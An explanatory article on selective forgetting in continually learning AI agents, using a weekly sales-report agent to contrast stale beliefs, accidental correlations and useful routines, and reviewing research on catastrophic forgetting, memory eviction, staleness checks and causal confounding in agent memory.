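# Selective forgetting in continual learning: keeping useful routines while correcting stale beliefs

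## What does a continually learning system store, and what can go wrong with it?

Continual learning means learning from a stream of experience during use, instead of in a single training run before deployment. Researchers studied it in small neural networks long before language models. It is now studied in agents, which are language models that act in steps through tools, such as a database or a mail program, and see the result of each step before taking the next. An agent that does the same job every week could get better at it, but only if it retains something from one week to the next. What it retains may be wrong from the start, or may become wrong later without anyone noticing. Selective forgetting means trying to remove the wrong parts while keeping the useful ones.

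*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, describes the usual agent as episodic, meaning that it takes a task, calls its tools, returns an answer and resets, carrying nothing over by default. The reset is a defect for learning, but it also erases every mistaken conclusion. Ding and colleagues point out that once an agent keeps records between tasks, an old summary can override fresh evidence merely because it ranks higher in a search, and a procedure from one successful run can be reused in a situation it no longer fits.

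### A weekly sales report

Take an agent that produces a company's weekly sales report. Every Monday it queries the database for the past week's orders, converts the prices into dollars, checks that the lines add up to the totals, and sends the result to the sales team. It relies on two pieces of information: the orders are in a table named `orders_v1`, and the prices in that table are in cents.

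It also clears a cache, a temporary copy of data that a program keeps to save time, before it runs the query. Nobody told it to do this. Its first successful run happened to begin that way, and the agent saved those steps and has followed them ever since. For nineteen weeks the reports are correct.

### Where learning can persist

What the agent has learned can sit in the model's weights, in its current context, or in external memory.

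The weights are the numbers on a neural network's connections, which training adjusts. They normally stay fixed after a model's release. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article for general readers in Transformer, explains that telling a model in a chat that it did well doesn't change its weights, and that when a chat product seems to remember a user, the model is consulting a separate database. The context is the text the model is currently processing, including the instruction, the conversation so far, and the output of tools. New information in the context takes effect at once but is lost when the session ends. External memory consists of text or records that are kept outside the weights and outlast the session. The system searches this memory and copies what seems relevant into the context.

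In the sales example, the general ability to write a database query comes from the weights. This Monday's rows are in the context, and the saved steps, including the table's name, are in a file in external memory.

The places where a system can store knowledge differ most in how easily someone can correct a mistake. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a framework paper that classifies existing systems, notes that someone can open a single entry in an external store, change it or restore an earlier version. Knowledge in the weights is spread over many parameters, so it is much harder to find, date or delete. But the system can use that knowledge without searching for it, and the knowledge may generalize beyond the case that produced it.

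A fixed model with a growing pile of notes is not a complete answer either. Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* that long contexts require more computation and degrade performance, while a model whose weights never change cannot follow a fundamental shift in its environment. They want fast learning through context and memory, with rare and careful updates of the weights. This is a proposal from a position paper, not a result. Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni (2026) write in *Language Models Need Sleep* that existing models cannot effectively move what they pick up in context into their long-term parameters. They propose an offline phase for doing so, which Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* treats as research that Google has not shipped.

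(Three places is a simplification. Some systems also save the internal numerical states that a model computes while it reads, and Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, give such "latent" memory a category of its own.)

### Episodes, beliefs and routines

A record's location does not determine its type. Psychologists have distinguished memory for particular events from memory for general facts since Tulving's work of 1972. ACT-R and Soar, two computer models of human cognition, added a distinction between facts and rules for action, and researchers now use the same terms to describe language agents.

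An episode is the raw record of one attempt at a task: what the agent observed, what it did and how that turned out. A belief is a stored claim about the world, a user or an environment that can be true or false. "Prices are in cents" is a belief. A routine is a stored procedure for doing a kind of task, and the standard for it is whether it works. Querying, converting, checking and sending make up a routine. ("Belief" here implies nothing about a mind. A line in a text file qualifies.)

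Routines can help agents considerably. *SoK* (2026), a survey of stored skills in agents, cites a benchmark in which access to curated skills raised agents' pass rates by 16.2 percentage points. Because those skills were curated, the result is weak evidence for the value of whatever an agent writes down for itself.

Beliefs and routines are hard to separate because a routine can contain beliefs. "Divide each price by 100" is an instruction, but it only makes sense if the prices are in cents. The query likewise contains a belief about the table's name. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* therefore classifies a record by its use, so the same text counts as a fact when the agent retrieves it as a fact, and as a procedure when the agent retrieves it as an instruction. Suppose the agent keeps a note about the unit in one file and the division by 100 in another. If someone corrects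 the note but leaves the division in place, the next report will be wrong even though the note is now right.

A routine also tends to lose the reasons for its steps. *Learning to Remember* (2026), another survey, warns that procedures drop the evidence that justified them, so a workflow that succeeded through a shortcut specific to one test may end up as a general skill. The saved steps of the sales report have the same problem. The file lists "clear the cache" and "query the orders" as the same kind of instruction, and nothing in it shows that the report needs the query but may not need the cache cleared.

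### Writing, retrieving, revising, deleting

A memory system needs to write new records, retrieve old ones into the context, revise them and delete them. Many systems also consolidate, rewriting several episodes into a shorter general lesson. Memp, one of the systems that *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) evaluates, shows how this works for routines. It turns the record of a run into detailed step-by-step instructions and a more general script, retrieves these for later tasks, and then adds, modifies or deletes entries according to how the execution went.

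*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* writes the general process as one update rule:

$$M_{t+1} = T(M_t, e_t; \pi_t)$$

Here $M_t$ is the content of memory at time $t$, and $e_t$ is the new experience, including actions and their outcomes. The policy $\pi_t$ is the system's rules for deciding what to do with that experience, and $T$ is the transition that produces the next state of memory. The formula is very general, but it separates faults in the memory's content from faults in the policy. Deleting the cache step would repair the content. But if the policy keeps saving every step of a successful run as though all of them were necessary, the system will store the next unnecessary step too.

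Changing a memory also doesn't guarantee that the agent's behavior will change. The same paper lists four conditions for a memory to help: the record has to survive, the system has to retrieve it, the agent has to use it in its reasoning, and using it has to improve the result. A correction can fail at any of these steps. For example, the agent might store "prices are now in dollars" but never retrieve that line, and keep dividing the prices as before.

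In Ding and colleagues' corpus, more of the work deals with accumulating and retrieving records than with correcting or discarding them. They classified the work themselves, and they present the corpus as an overview of the field rather than a complete list.

### Out of date, or never a cause

A stale belief was true when the agent stored it but has since become false. An accidental, or spurious, correlation is an association in stored experience that reflects no causal link. For example, an agent might clear the cache before a report succeeds and store the two events as linked, even though clearing the cache did not cause the success. An agent can also store plain errors, which were false from the start, such as a claim based on a misread column heading.

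A stale belief was correct until a certain date, and it can still be needed for work on older data. For example, if someone asks in week 30 for a recalculation of week 12 from a backup of the old table, the system needs to know that the prices in the backup are in cents. For this reason, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* distinguishes correcting a false record from invalidation, which means marking a once-accurate record as no longer current without erasing it.

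An accidental correlation has no such date. It can be mistaken without anything in the world changing, so no event is certain to expose it, and repetition makes it look more reliable. After nineteen weeks, the agent has nineteen successful runs that began with a cleared cache and no runs without a cleared cache to compare them with.

### Forgetting too much

The opposite danger is losing knowledge that is still good. Researchers have studied this problem for longer, mostly in relation to weights. Around 1990, McCloskey and Cohen, and separately Ratcliff, observed that a neural network could lose nearly everything it had learned when it learned something new. They called this catastrophic interference, and it also became known as catastrophic forgetting.

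*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts an experiment by McCloskey and Cohen. A network first trained on the 17 addition facts that involve a one, from 1+1 up to 9+1 and 1+9, until it answered them all correctly. It then trained on the 17 facts that involve a two. Within one to five rounds of the new training, its score on the ones had fallen from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by round 15 the network got none of them right. People forget more slowly. In an older experiment by Barnes and Underwood, subjects learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables, and they forgot the first list fairly gradually.

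The network forgets because it stores everything it knows in the same weights, so adjusting them to fit the twos damages what it learned about the ones. Sharing weights also lets networks generalize, so researchers can't simply eliminate it. The network sometimes loses less than it appears to. Researchers found that a network that had apparently forgotten everything could often relearn the old material very quickly, though later work showed that this does not always hold.

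The problem persists in modern language models, though they are very different from a network that adds small numbers. Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025), in *Introducing Nested Learning*, present their method as a way to mitigate it, and theirs is one of many such methods.

French treats catastrophic forgetting as the extreme form of the trade-off between stability, the ability to keep what was learned, and plasticity, the ability to learn something new. The term for this trade-off was in use by 1984, when Grossberg asked, in *Some Psychophysiological and Pharmacological Correlates of a Developmental, Cognitive, and Motivational Theory*, how a system can achieve "stability without rigidity and adaptability without chaos". One of his examples was how adults reach for things they see. Their hand-eye coordination seems fixed, but it adapts rapidly when they put on inverting prisms.

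Grossberg held that an adaptive system should resist fluctuations that don't affect whether its behavior succeeds and respond quickly to those that do. This rule is sensible but insufficient for the sales agent. Clearing the cache has never made a report fail, so a system that changes only in response to failure will keep clearing it indefinitely.

A system that stores knowledge outside its weights still faces the trade-off. New notes do not overwrite old ones the way new sums overwrote old sums, but as the store grows, a useful record can rank so low in the search results that the agent never sees it again. The agent then loses the ability that the record supported, even though the file is intact. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* describes this as functional forgetting.

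### Week 20

In week 20 an engineer migrates the database. The orders table is now `orders_v2`, and its prices are in dollars.

| In the agent's memory | What it is | What should happen to it |
|---|---|---|
| Query, convert, check, send | Routine | Survive |
| The table is `orders_v1` | Stale belief | Change, here and in the query |
| Prices are in cents | Stale belief | Change, here and in the conversion step |
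| Clear the cache first | Step that rests on an accidental correlation | Face a test |

The agent doesn't have this table. On Monday morning, it gets only an error message that `orders_v1` doesn't exist. It could wrongly conclude that the whole routine has stopped working and delete it, including the order of the steps, the check and the list of recipients, which are all still fine. It would do better to look up the new name and update the query.

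The query then runs, and the agent divides by 100 as before. The table used to store a $25.00 item as 2500, but it now stores it as 25.00, so the report lists it at 25 cents. The check on the totals misses this error because the lines and the totals are too small by the same factor and still agree. Only a comparison with something outside the report, such as last week's revenue or the payments that reached the bank, would show the error. Without one, the agent sends a report that is wrong by a factor of 100 and stores the run as a success, which adds another apparent confirmation of the belief that the table stores amounts in cents.

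The migration provides no evidence about whether the cache step matters. To find out, the agent would have to skip the step once, preferably in a trial run whose result isn't sent to anyone, and check whether the report is still correct.

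## Why must a system that keeps running both retain and delete?

If the sales agent emptied its memory every Sunday night, it would avoid acting on last month's facts, but it would spend part of every Monday finding the right table, working out the unit of the prices and asking who should get the report. If it kept every line it wrote, "prices are in cents" would still be in the file long after week 20. Both policies are easy to run, and one of them is good enough for some work. The choice depends on how long relearning takes, how often a task comes back and how fast the world changes.

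### Learning on a limited budget

Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, put these considerations on one scale. They look for the policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest average reward over an endless run without exceeding a limit on computation. The quantity to maximize is

$$\frac{\text{expected value of } (R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_T)}{T} \quad \text{as } T \text{ grows without end}$$

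Here $R_1$ is the reward for the first action, $R_2$ the reward for the second, and so on, and $T$ is the length of the run. On this measure, an agent earns nothing just for remembering, and forgetting reduces its reward only if it needs the information again. It then loses reward until it has relearned the information. Researchers had more often tested networks on every task the networks had ever seen, so a network lost points even for forgetting a task that would never return.

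Kumar and colleagues trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits. Each task scrambled the pixels and labels in its own way, so learning one task helped little with the next. The first task returned every second turn, and the others appeared only once. The networks trained on new images and on old ones from a replay buffer, a store of past examples. One network's buffer held a million examples, and another's held a thousand. The network with the small buffer quickly forgot the tasks that appeared once, but its average accuracy was about the same as that of the network with the large buffer.

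A third agent erased both its network and its buffer after each task, so it had to relearn the recurring task every time. It did worse than an agent that never reset when tasks lasted 2,000 steps, but about as well when they lasted 20,000. If relearning took 500 steps, it would take up a quarter of the shorter task but only 2.5% of the longer one. By the same logic, an agent that closes a company's accounts on one day a year has a strong reason to keep the routine, even though it rarely uses it, because relearning it could take up most of that day.

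The result changed when the researchers shrank the network. With only 10 units in each hidden layer, instead of 1,000, the agent that never reset lost plasticity and got worse over time, while the one that kept starting over did better. Both agents had buffers of the same size, but one regularly erased everything. *How Does AI Decide What Is Worth Remembering?*, a Rice Business Wisdom article for general readers, describes the result as larger-memory systems becoming less flexible, which isn't quite what the experiment tested. The experiment is evidence that a very small network can benefit from a reset, but not that a large text file makes an agent rigid when the model reading it doesn't train.

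How long information stays true also affects whether it is worth acquiring. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which an agent earns a point for every head. Coin 1 lands heads 80% of the time. Coin 2 lands either always heads or always tails, with equal probability, and a new coin may replace it at each step. If the chance of replacement is one in 1,000, the agent should try coin 2 now and then, because a coin that always lands heads will last about 1,000 tosses. If the chance is 999 in 1,000, seeing one toss of coin 2 gives the agent almost no help in predicting the next, so it should always toss coin 1.

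### More records, worse examples

An agent that stores text is usually limited by space in its context, not on disk. A system typically copies only a handful of records into the context for each task, and every new record competes for those places.

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an agent stores every attempt it makes. They used three agents: one answered questions about health records, one planned driving routes and one detected attacks on a network. With a fixed memory of 100 correct examples, the health agent got 16.89% of its questions right. When it added all its own attempts, the memory grew to 2,411 records and accuracy fell to 13.04%. The driving agent's success rate fell from 40.53% to 32.48%, and the network agent's barely changed.

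When a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agents tended to copy the stored output, including any mistakes, and then stored the copy as another example. But when Xiong and colleagues stored only attempts that passed a comparison with the right answers, the health agent reached 38.86% and the driving agent 50.94%. Experience was therefore very valuable if someone could tell which of it was good, but an agent at work usually has no right answers to check against.

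Xiong and colleagues also tried deleting records after they had been stored. Removing the ones that the health agent seldom retrieved cut its selected store from 1,012 records to 302 without reducing accuracy. Removing records that had led to poor results raised accuracy from 38.89% to 42.65%, but this method depends heavily on how well those results are judged. When the judge was a language model without the answers, the network agent's accuracy fell from 60.67% to 53.08%, and they think the judge sometimes threw out good examples. The first method would delete the routine for the annual accounts, which is seldom retrieved but still needed.

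It is less clear that an agent needs a sophisticated deletion policy. In *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Reddy (2026) ran a language model on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The model completed an average of 86 of 100 tasks without memory and 97.5 with a memory that kept everything. Reddy also tested keeping only the newest 50 records, and TraceRetain, which scores records on features such as success, age and redundancy and deletes those with the lowest scores. The differences among these memory policies were too small to interpret. In one run, deleting records at random did as well as one version of TraceRetain.

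Reddy then added three failed attempts at the same task after every real record, so 75% of what the system wrote was noise. The search had trouble avoiding these attempts because they had the same task description as the real record. Among the five records retrieved for each task, the share that was relevant fell from 20.2% to 12.4% with unlimited memory and from 15.8% to 3.8% when the system kept the newest 50. With the tuned version of TraceRetain, it fell only from 16.9% to 16.6%. But the agent still completed 95, 94 and 97 of 100 tasks with these three setups, respectively. Those differences are too small to rank the setups from a single run, and Reddy acknowledges that this kind of noise favors TraceRetain. The clearest benefit came from having a memory at all. In the noisy run, the agent took 18.35 steps per task without one and 11.61 with TraceRetain.

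Other comparisons don't produce a consistent winner either. In *Forgetful but Faithful* (2025), random deletion got the best overall score, 0.635, against 0.602 for deleting the oldest record first and 0.589 for a hybrid method. That score includes cost, where simple methods had their largest advantage, so it doesn't show that random deletion keeps the best records. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) reports that deleting the oldest record did worse than deleting the least recently used one in every setting, and cites an earlier study of agent memories that found the opposite.

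### When the facts reverse

The chores in ALFWorld don't change, so a successful record from the first day is still a good example on the last day. A much stronger case for deletion comes from tests in which stored facts become false.

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, a preprint, built streams of 160 tasks in four phases: a stable phase, one with light changes, a full reversal in which the tool that used to work no longer did, and a return. They compared having no memory with an append-only memory, which keeps every record in use. The append-only memory did well while the facts held. During the reversal it did worse than nothing:

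| Success rate during the reversal | Append-only | No memory | TEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tools | 0.210 | 0.309 | 0.950 |
| Real files and tools | 0.203 | 0.298 | 0.950 |
| User preferences | 0.138 | 0.837 | 0.872 |

TEPA, the system they propose, files each record under a key for what the record is about, such as which tool to use for a type of file. It counts how often new evidence under that key agrees with the record and how often it conflicts. With $s$ agreements and $f$ conflicts, its estimate that the record is valid is

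$$\frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

TEPA withdraws the record from search if this value drops below 0.3 after at least five observations, or if fewer than 34% of recent outcomes support the record. It stays in an archive, and records under other keys stay in use. A success rate of 0.950 means about two failures in the reversal's 40 tasks. Most failures came right after the change, before enough conflicting evidence had built up. A cruder method that cleared the whole memory after a failure reached 0.796 on the simulated tools.

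Zhou and colleagues also give a condition for when an agent would do better with no memory. This happens when the probability that the search returns a stale record, multiplied by the probability that the agent follows it, is larger than the benefit from the records that are still true.

In the three tests in the table, though, a fixed program made the decisions instead of a language model. The tests show that the mechanism works as intended, but not how often a real agent would follow a stale record. Over the whole preference stream, TEPA did no better than having no memory. On the longest version of an outside benchmark, where a language model did answer the questions, append-only memory scored 0.350 and TEPA scored 0.000. Zhou and colleagues attribute that failure to the difficulty of choosing the right records from a very long history, which withdrawing stale ones doesn't solve.

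### Keep, drop or recheck

A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates why the household agent could keep everything while the agent in the reversal could not.

Suppose a kind of fact changes at a constant rate $r$, and the agent last knew a record to be true $t$ months ago. The probability that it is still valid is

$$p = e^{-rt}$$

Using the record gains $b$ if it is valid and costs $c$ if it is stale, compared with not using it. On average, then, using it is worth $pb - (1-p)c$. This is positive as long as

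$$p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

Setting $e^{-rt}$ equal to the right-hand side and solving for $t$ gives the age at which to drop the record:

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{b+c}{c}$$

With $b = 1$ and $c = 4$, the agent should use a record only while it is at least 80% likely to be valid. For a fact that changes every 6 months on average ($r = 1/6$), that likelihood falls to 80% after about 1.3 months. For a routine that changes every 60 months, it takes about 13 months. In ALFWorld, $r$ is close to zero, so records almost never need to be dropped. In the reversal, many records become false at once.

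No single expiry age suits both the fact and the routine:

| Expiry age for all records | The fact at that age | The routine at that age |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 months | 80% likely to be valid, dropped on time | 98% likely to be valid, dropped far too early |
| 6 months | 37% likely to be valid, used far too long | 90% likely to be valid, dropped too early |
| 13 months | 11% likely to be valid, used far too long | 80% likely to be valid, dropped on time |

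The compromise in the middle row makes both mistakes. It keeps the fact until each use loses 2.2 on average, and it deletes the routine, which loses about 0.5 each time the agent would have used it.

The agent can also check the record first, at a cost $k$. Suppose the check always gives the right answer, and the agent then uses the record only if it is valid. That is worth $pb - k$. Checking beats using the record blindly when $k < (1-p)c$, and it beats dropping the record when $k < pb$. The most the agent should pay for a check is therefore the smaller of the two:

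$$\min\{(1-p)\,c,\; p\,b\}$$

The value of a check is close to zero when a record is almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and highest where the agent would otherwise be undecided. If a check is justified only when its value exceeds 0.2, the agent should use the six-month fact freely for about nine days, check it before each use until it is almost ten months old, and then drop it. It should use the routine freely for about three months. A check that also returns the new value, as looking up a table's name does, is worth more and can be justified even when the old value is almost certainly wrong.

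The costs depend on the action as well as the record. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) describes an agent about to ship either printed documents or a valuable item to a stored address. Rechecking the address would cost more than losing the documents, so the agent should send them without checking. It should confirm the address before shipping the valuable item, and decline to ship if it can't. Under the rule, with $b = 1$, acting requires only a 9% chance of being right if a mistake costs 0.1, but a 99% chance if it costs 99. The same address can be too doubtful for one purpose and fine for another, which is a reason to mark old records instead of erasing them.

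The system must also measure a memory's age from the right event. *FSFM* (Gu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same exponential curve to fade memories, at different rates for different types, but it measures time since a memory was last reinforced, for instance by use. This is a sensible way to decide what an agent is likely to need, but a poor guide to what is true. The sales agent reads "prices are in cents" every Monday, so by this measure the belief would never be more than a week old.

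### Paying for checks

Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *ERRAND*, a preprint, arrive at the same expression for the value of a check and test a system built on it. Their model also allows a fact to change back. If $q$ is the probability that a record is stale, then after a further time $\Delta$ without evidence it becomes

$$q(t+\Delta) = q^\infty + \big(q(t) - q^\infty\big)e^{-\kappa\Delta}$$

where $\kappa$ is the rate of changing plus the rate of changing back, and $q^\infty$ is the level at which the doubt settles. For a fact that never changes back, $q^\infty$ is 1 and the formula reduces to the simple rule above. But take a road that floods close one day in ten. The doubt about "the road is open" never rises above 10%, and an agent that can tolerate 20% has no reason to drop the belief at any age.

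Wu and colleagues gave a language model 26 facts about a simulated world and let it work for 2,000 steps while paths closed, settings changed and prices moved unannounced. With no upkeep, it succeeded on 85.8% of the steps that relied on facts that were still true and 6.3% of those that relied on facts that had changed. Checking facts drew on the same limited budget of actions as the work itself. The ERRAND system ranks possible checks by their value per action, accounting for how often the agent uses the fact and how long the answer will stay useful. At the standard budget, its success rate was 10 percentage points higher than that of a system that checked eagerly without weighing the value of each check. With an unlimited budget, the eager system used 70.7% of its steps for checking, compared with 11.0% for ERRAND.

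Much of the saving comes from checks that the agent makes in the course of its tasks, with no extra work. When the agent takes a path, it finds out whether the path is open. It therefore keeps the facts it uses most up to date and can use its budget to check the rest. This works only if a false belief causes a visible failure, as it does when the agent tries to take a closed path. The sales agent's wrong prices caused no visible failure.

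Some evidence suggests that language models are not good at choosing what to check. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) gave models six inherited memories and a limited number of checks, and the models often relied on an outdated constraint without checking it. Better rules for choosing which memory to check could restore accurate decisions.

All of this requires an estimate of $r$, and the past may be a poor guide to it. In Wu and colleagues' tests, systems that gave each fact a fixed half-life did badly once changes stopped coming on a regular schedule, while ERRAND's results held steady. Changes can also happen together. The migration in week 20 changed the table's name and the unit of the prices on the same day, so an agent that discovers the new name has good reason to recheck the unit immediately, even if it confirmed the unit the week before.

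## How do accidental correlations become fixed in memory?

Expiry ages are meant for beliefs that were once true, but the sales agent's cache step never mattered. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), a preprint on accidental correlations in agents' memories, gives two reasons why memory makes this kind of mistake worse. First, a false connection that a model draws while answering a question normally disappears with the session, but one stored in external memory is available for every later task. Second, when the agent acts on that record, the system saves the agent's actions as a new record, which adds to the apparent evidence for the connection.

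### How a habit fills the memory

A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong the feedback can be. Suppose that the agent, left to itself, would clear the cache in 10% of its runs, and that clearing it makes no difference to the result. The first run happens to include the step. Before each later report, the agent picks a stored run at random and copies it with probability $f$. Otherwise it decides afresh. If the memory holds $n$ runs and a share $x_n$ of them include the step, the expected share after the next run is

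$$x_{n+1} = \frac{n x_n + f x_n + (1-f)\times 0.1}{n+1}$$

| Chance of copying a stored run | Expected share of 30 stored runs that include the step |
|---|---|
| 0% | 13% |
| 50% | 28% |
| 90% | 76% |
| 100% | 100% |

Without copying, an accidental step in the first run soon becomes one odd record among many. When the agent copies earlier runs 90% of the time, about three-quarters of the runs include a step it would otherwise take one time in ten. The sales agent is in the last row because it follows the same saved file every Monday. If the system also consolidates its episodes, it may turn the habit into a general rule.

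B. F. Skinner described a similar loop in birds. For *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), he kept pigeons at 75% of their well-fed weight and used a clock to give them food at regular intervals, often every 15 seconds, whatever they were doing. Six of the eight birds developed a clear habit. One turned counter-clockwise around the cage, and another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner. Skinner proposed that a bird happened to be making some movement when the food came and became more likely to repeat it, so the next food was more likely to follow the same movement. After he stopped the food, one bird hopped from side to side more than 10,000 times before the habit nearly disappeared.

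Other researchers doubted that chance explained these habits. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) repeated the study in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, and Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, report that those birds all came to peck the wall around the food hopper shortly before the food arrived. In their own version, Timberlake and Lucas saw no pecking at that wall, but their four birds behaved almost identically, mostly bobbing and stepping along it. If accidents had created the habits, each bird should have had a different one. They concluded that the movements were probably part of how pigeons naturally look for food, though accidental rewards might still contribute. Skinner held to his view, writing in *Upon Further Reflection* (excerpted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation) that he had repeated the observation many times and that the form of each ritual was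 unpredictable.

The same doubt can apply to an agent. If copies of the sales agent that start with empty memories all clear the cache, the habit probably comes from the model's training, not from one lucky run. Deleting the step from the file would then not be enough, because the agent would soon write it back.

### Thirty successes and nothing to compare them with

Suppose that the agent's memory holds 30 successful reports, and all 30 runs began with a cleared cache.

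| | Report succeeded | Report failed |
|---|---|---|
| Cache cleared | 30 | 0 |
| Cache not cleared | 0 | 0 |

Finding out whether the step matters requires comparing the two rows, but the second row is empty. Strictly speaking, the data contain no correlation, because a correlation requires the step to vary.

More successes of the same kind would not help. Let $p$ be the probability that a run with a cleared cache succeeds. If the step is necessary, the probability of 30 successes is $p^{30}$. If the step is useless, the probability is also $p^{30}$. The ratio between the two is

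$$\frac{p^{30}}{p^{30}} = 1$$

and it would still be 1 after 3,000 successes. Whatever the agent had reason to believe about the step before the first run, it has the same reason to believe now. A single successful run without the step would show that the step is not indispensable.

A memory system can easily miss this because the same 30 runs are good evidence that the routine as a whole works. TEPA's count of agreements and conflicts would give the routine an estimated validity of $(30+1)/(30+2)$, or about 97%. That estimate is reasonable for the whole routine but misleading when the system applies it to each step.

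The table would look the same for the database query, which the report does need. All 30 successful runs included the query, and no run omitted it. Telling the two steps apart requires knowledge from outside the record of successes, such as the fact that the query supplies the figures in the report. The model's weights may well contain that knowledge, but counting successes does not use it.

### Shared causes, recorded and unrecorded

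In the cache example, a step never varies, but an agent can also form a false link when its memory holds plenty of variation. *The Trap of Trajectory* distinguishes three causal patterns that can produce such a link: explicit confounding, unmeasured confounding and collider bias.

A confounder is a common cause of two things that do not affect each other. In explicit confounding, the data include that cause. One example in the paper comes from WebShop, a simulated online shop in which an agent must buy products that meet written requirements. Reputable brands tend to get high customer ratings and to sell products that meet common requirements. An agent's memory therefore contains many successful purchases of highly rated items. When a customer asks for a waterproof item, the agent may then choose one with 4.7 stars without checking whether it is waterproof.

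Because the catalog lists the brand, a researcher can check whether the brand explains the link. For numerical variables, the paper uses the partial correlation. With $r$ for an ordinary correlation, the part of the link between $A$ and $B$ that remains after accounting for a third variable $Z$ is

$$r_{AB\mid Z} = \frac{r_{AB} - r_{AZ}\, r_{BZ}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AZ}^2)(1-r_{BZ}^2)}}$$

In the shopping example, the correlation between rating and success falls from 0.51 to 0.09 after controlling for brand. This would happen if brand had a correlation of 0.68 with both rating and success, since $(0.51 - 0.68^2)/(1 - 0.68^2)$ is about 0.09. (The 0.68 is an illustration, not a figure from the paper.) The information needed to correct the mistake was therefore available, but memory systems usually retrieve records by their similarity to the current task and rarely compare purchases within one brand.

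In unmeasured confounding, the common cause is missing from the data. The paper's example, from the household tasks in ALFWorld, is an agent that explores a room in a spiral. Well-tuned agents both explore this way and complete more tasks. The memory contains the spiral and the success but not how well the agent was tuned, so nobody can compare agents that were tuned equally well. A badly tuned agent that copies the spiral from these records will gain nothing from it.

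A confounded cue can remain a good predictor for a long time. As long as most highly rated items come from reputable brands, the shopping agent will often be right to rely on ratings. It makes mistakes when the mix of products changes, or when it tries to succeed by copying something that accompanied earlier successes but didn't cause them.

### What storing only successes does

Collider bias comes from how records are selected. A collider is an effect with two or more causes. Even if the causes are independent, they can become correlated among records selected for that effect. An agent that stores only its successful attempts is selecting records in this way.

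Suppose an agent counts orders per day for different companies. The correct method is to convert the time of every order to the time zone of the company's head office, and the wrong method is to skip the conversion. Half of the tasks are easy because all the orders come from the head office's time zone, so skipping the conversion does no harm. The other half are hard because the orders come from several time zones. The agent uses the correct method half of the time, regardless of the task, and fails only when it uses the wrong method on a hard task.

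After 400 attempts, the expected numbers are:

| | Correct method | Wrong method |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 100 successes, stored | 100 successes, stored |
| Hard task | 100 successes, stored | 100 failures, discarded |

Among all 400 attempts, the method was correct in half of the easy tasks and half of the hard ones. Among the 300 stored attempts, it was correct in half of the easy tasks and all of the hard ones. The correlation between a correct method and an easy task is therefore 0 across all attempts but −0.5 across the stored ones, though nothing in the agent's work connects the two. The agent might infer that it chooses better methods when a task is hard.

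The memory also makes the two methods look equally good. The correct method succeeds every time and the wrong one half the time, but both have a 100% success rate in the stored records because the agent threw away the 100 failed attempts. A third of the records contain the wrong method, which the agent can copy on its next hard task.

How far a storage rule distorts the records depends on how often it keeps each kind of attempt. Let $s$ be the share that it keeps, with $C$ and $W$ for the correct and wrong methods and $E$ and $H$ for easy and hard tasks. If method and difficulty start out independent, the odds of a correct method on easy tasks, divided by the odds on hard tasks, become

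$$\frac{s_{CE}\; s_{WH}}{s_{WE}\; s_{CH}}$$

A ratio of 1 means no link, as when the agent keeps everything. Keeping only successes gives 0. If the agent kept all its successes and one failure in five, the ratio would be 0.2, and its memory of the wrong method would include at least some failures.

In WebShop, a low price and a good match with the customer's requirements can each lift a product into the top three search results. *The Trap of Trajectory* gives the example of an agent that mistakenly assumes a cheap product in the top three meets the requirements. But if either advantage is usually enough to get a product there, the ratio in the same formula is below 1, and a cheap product in the top three is *less* likely to meet the requirements than an expensive one. Selection would encourage the agent's assumption only if being both cheap and suitable gave a product an especially large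 boost. Selection can still create a false link, but the link's direction depends on the selection rule.

### A benchmark of planted correlations

*The Trap of Trajectory* tests memory systems with false links collected from four existing datasets: ALFWorld, WebShop, ScienceWorld (text simulations of school science experiments), and LoCoMo (conversations that span weeks or months).

The researchers divide each recorded run into steps, starting a new one whenever the agent reads from or writes to memory. They treat the query, the memory's content, the reasoning and the response at each step as variables, along with background facts such as the type of task. They then build a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. A statistical method called the PC algorithm removes a connection between two variables if they become independent once others are held fixed. Known facts about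 each dataset also constrain the graph. For example, a later step can't cause an earlier one, and under the household simulator's rules, cooling a tomato changes its temperature. Finally, the researchers look for pairs of variables that are associated even though no chain of arrows leads from one to the other, and sort them into the three types.

Each pair then has to pass two checks. First, the association must disappear when the researchers account for the proposed common cause. Second, it must behave as predicted when they change the data. They can replay household tasks and science experiments with one variable held fixed. For conversations and shopping trips, a language model rewrites the relevant part of the record, which is less reliable. The evidence is weakest for unmeasured causes, because the researchers can't hold them fixed and have to use a measured stand-in.

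This produced 21,972 pairs: 3,359 from ALFWorld, 6,260 from ScienceWorld, 1,808 from LoCoMo and 10,545 from WebShop. The LoCoMo pairs come from just 10 conversations, so they can hardly count as 1,808 independent observations.

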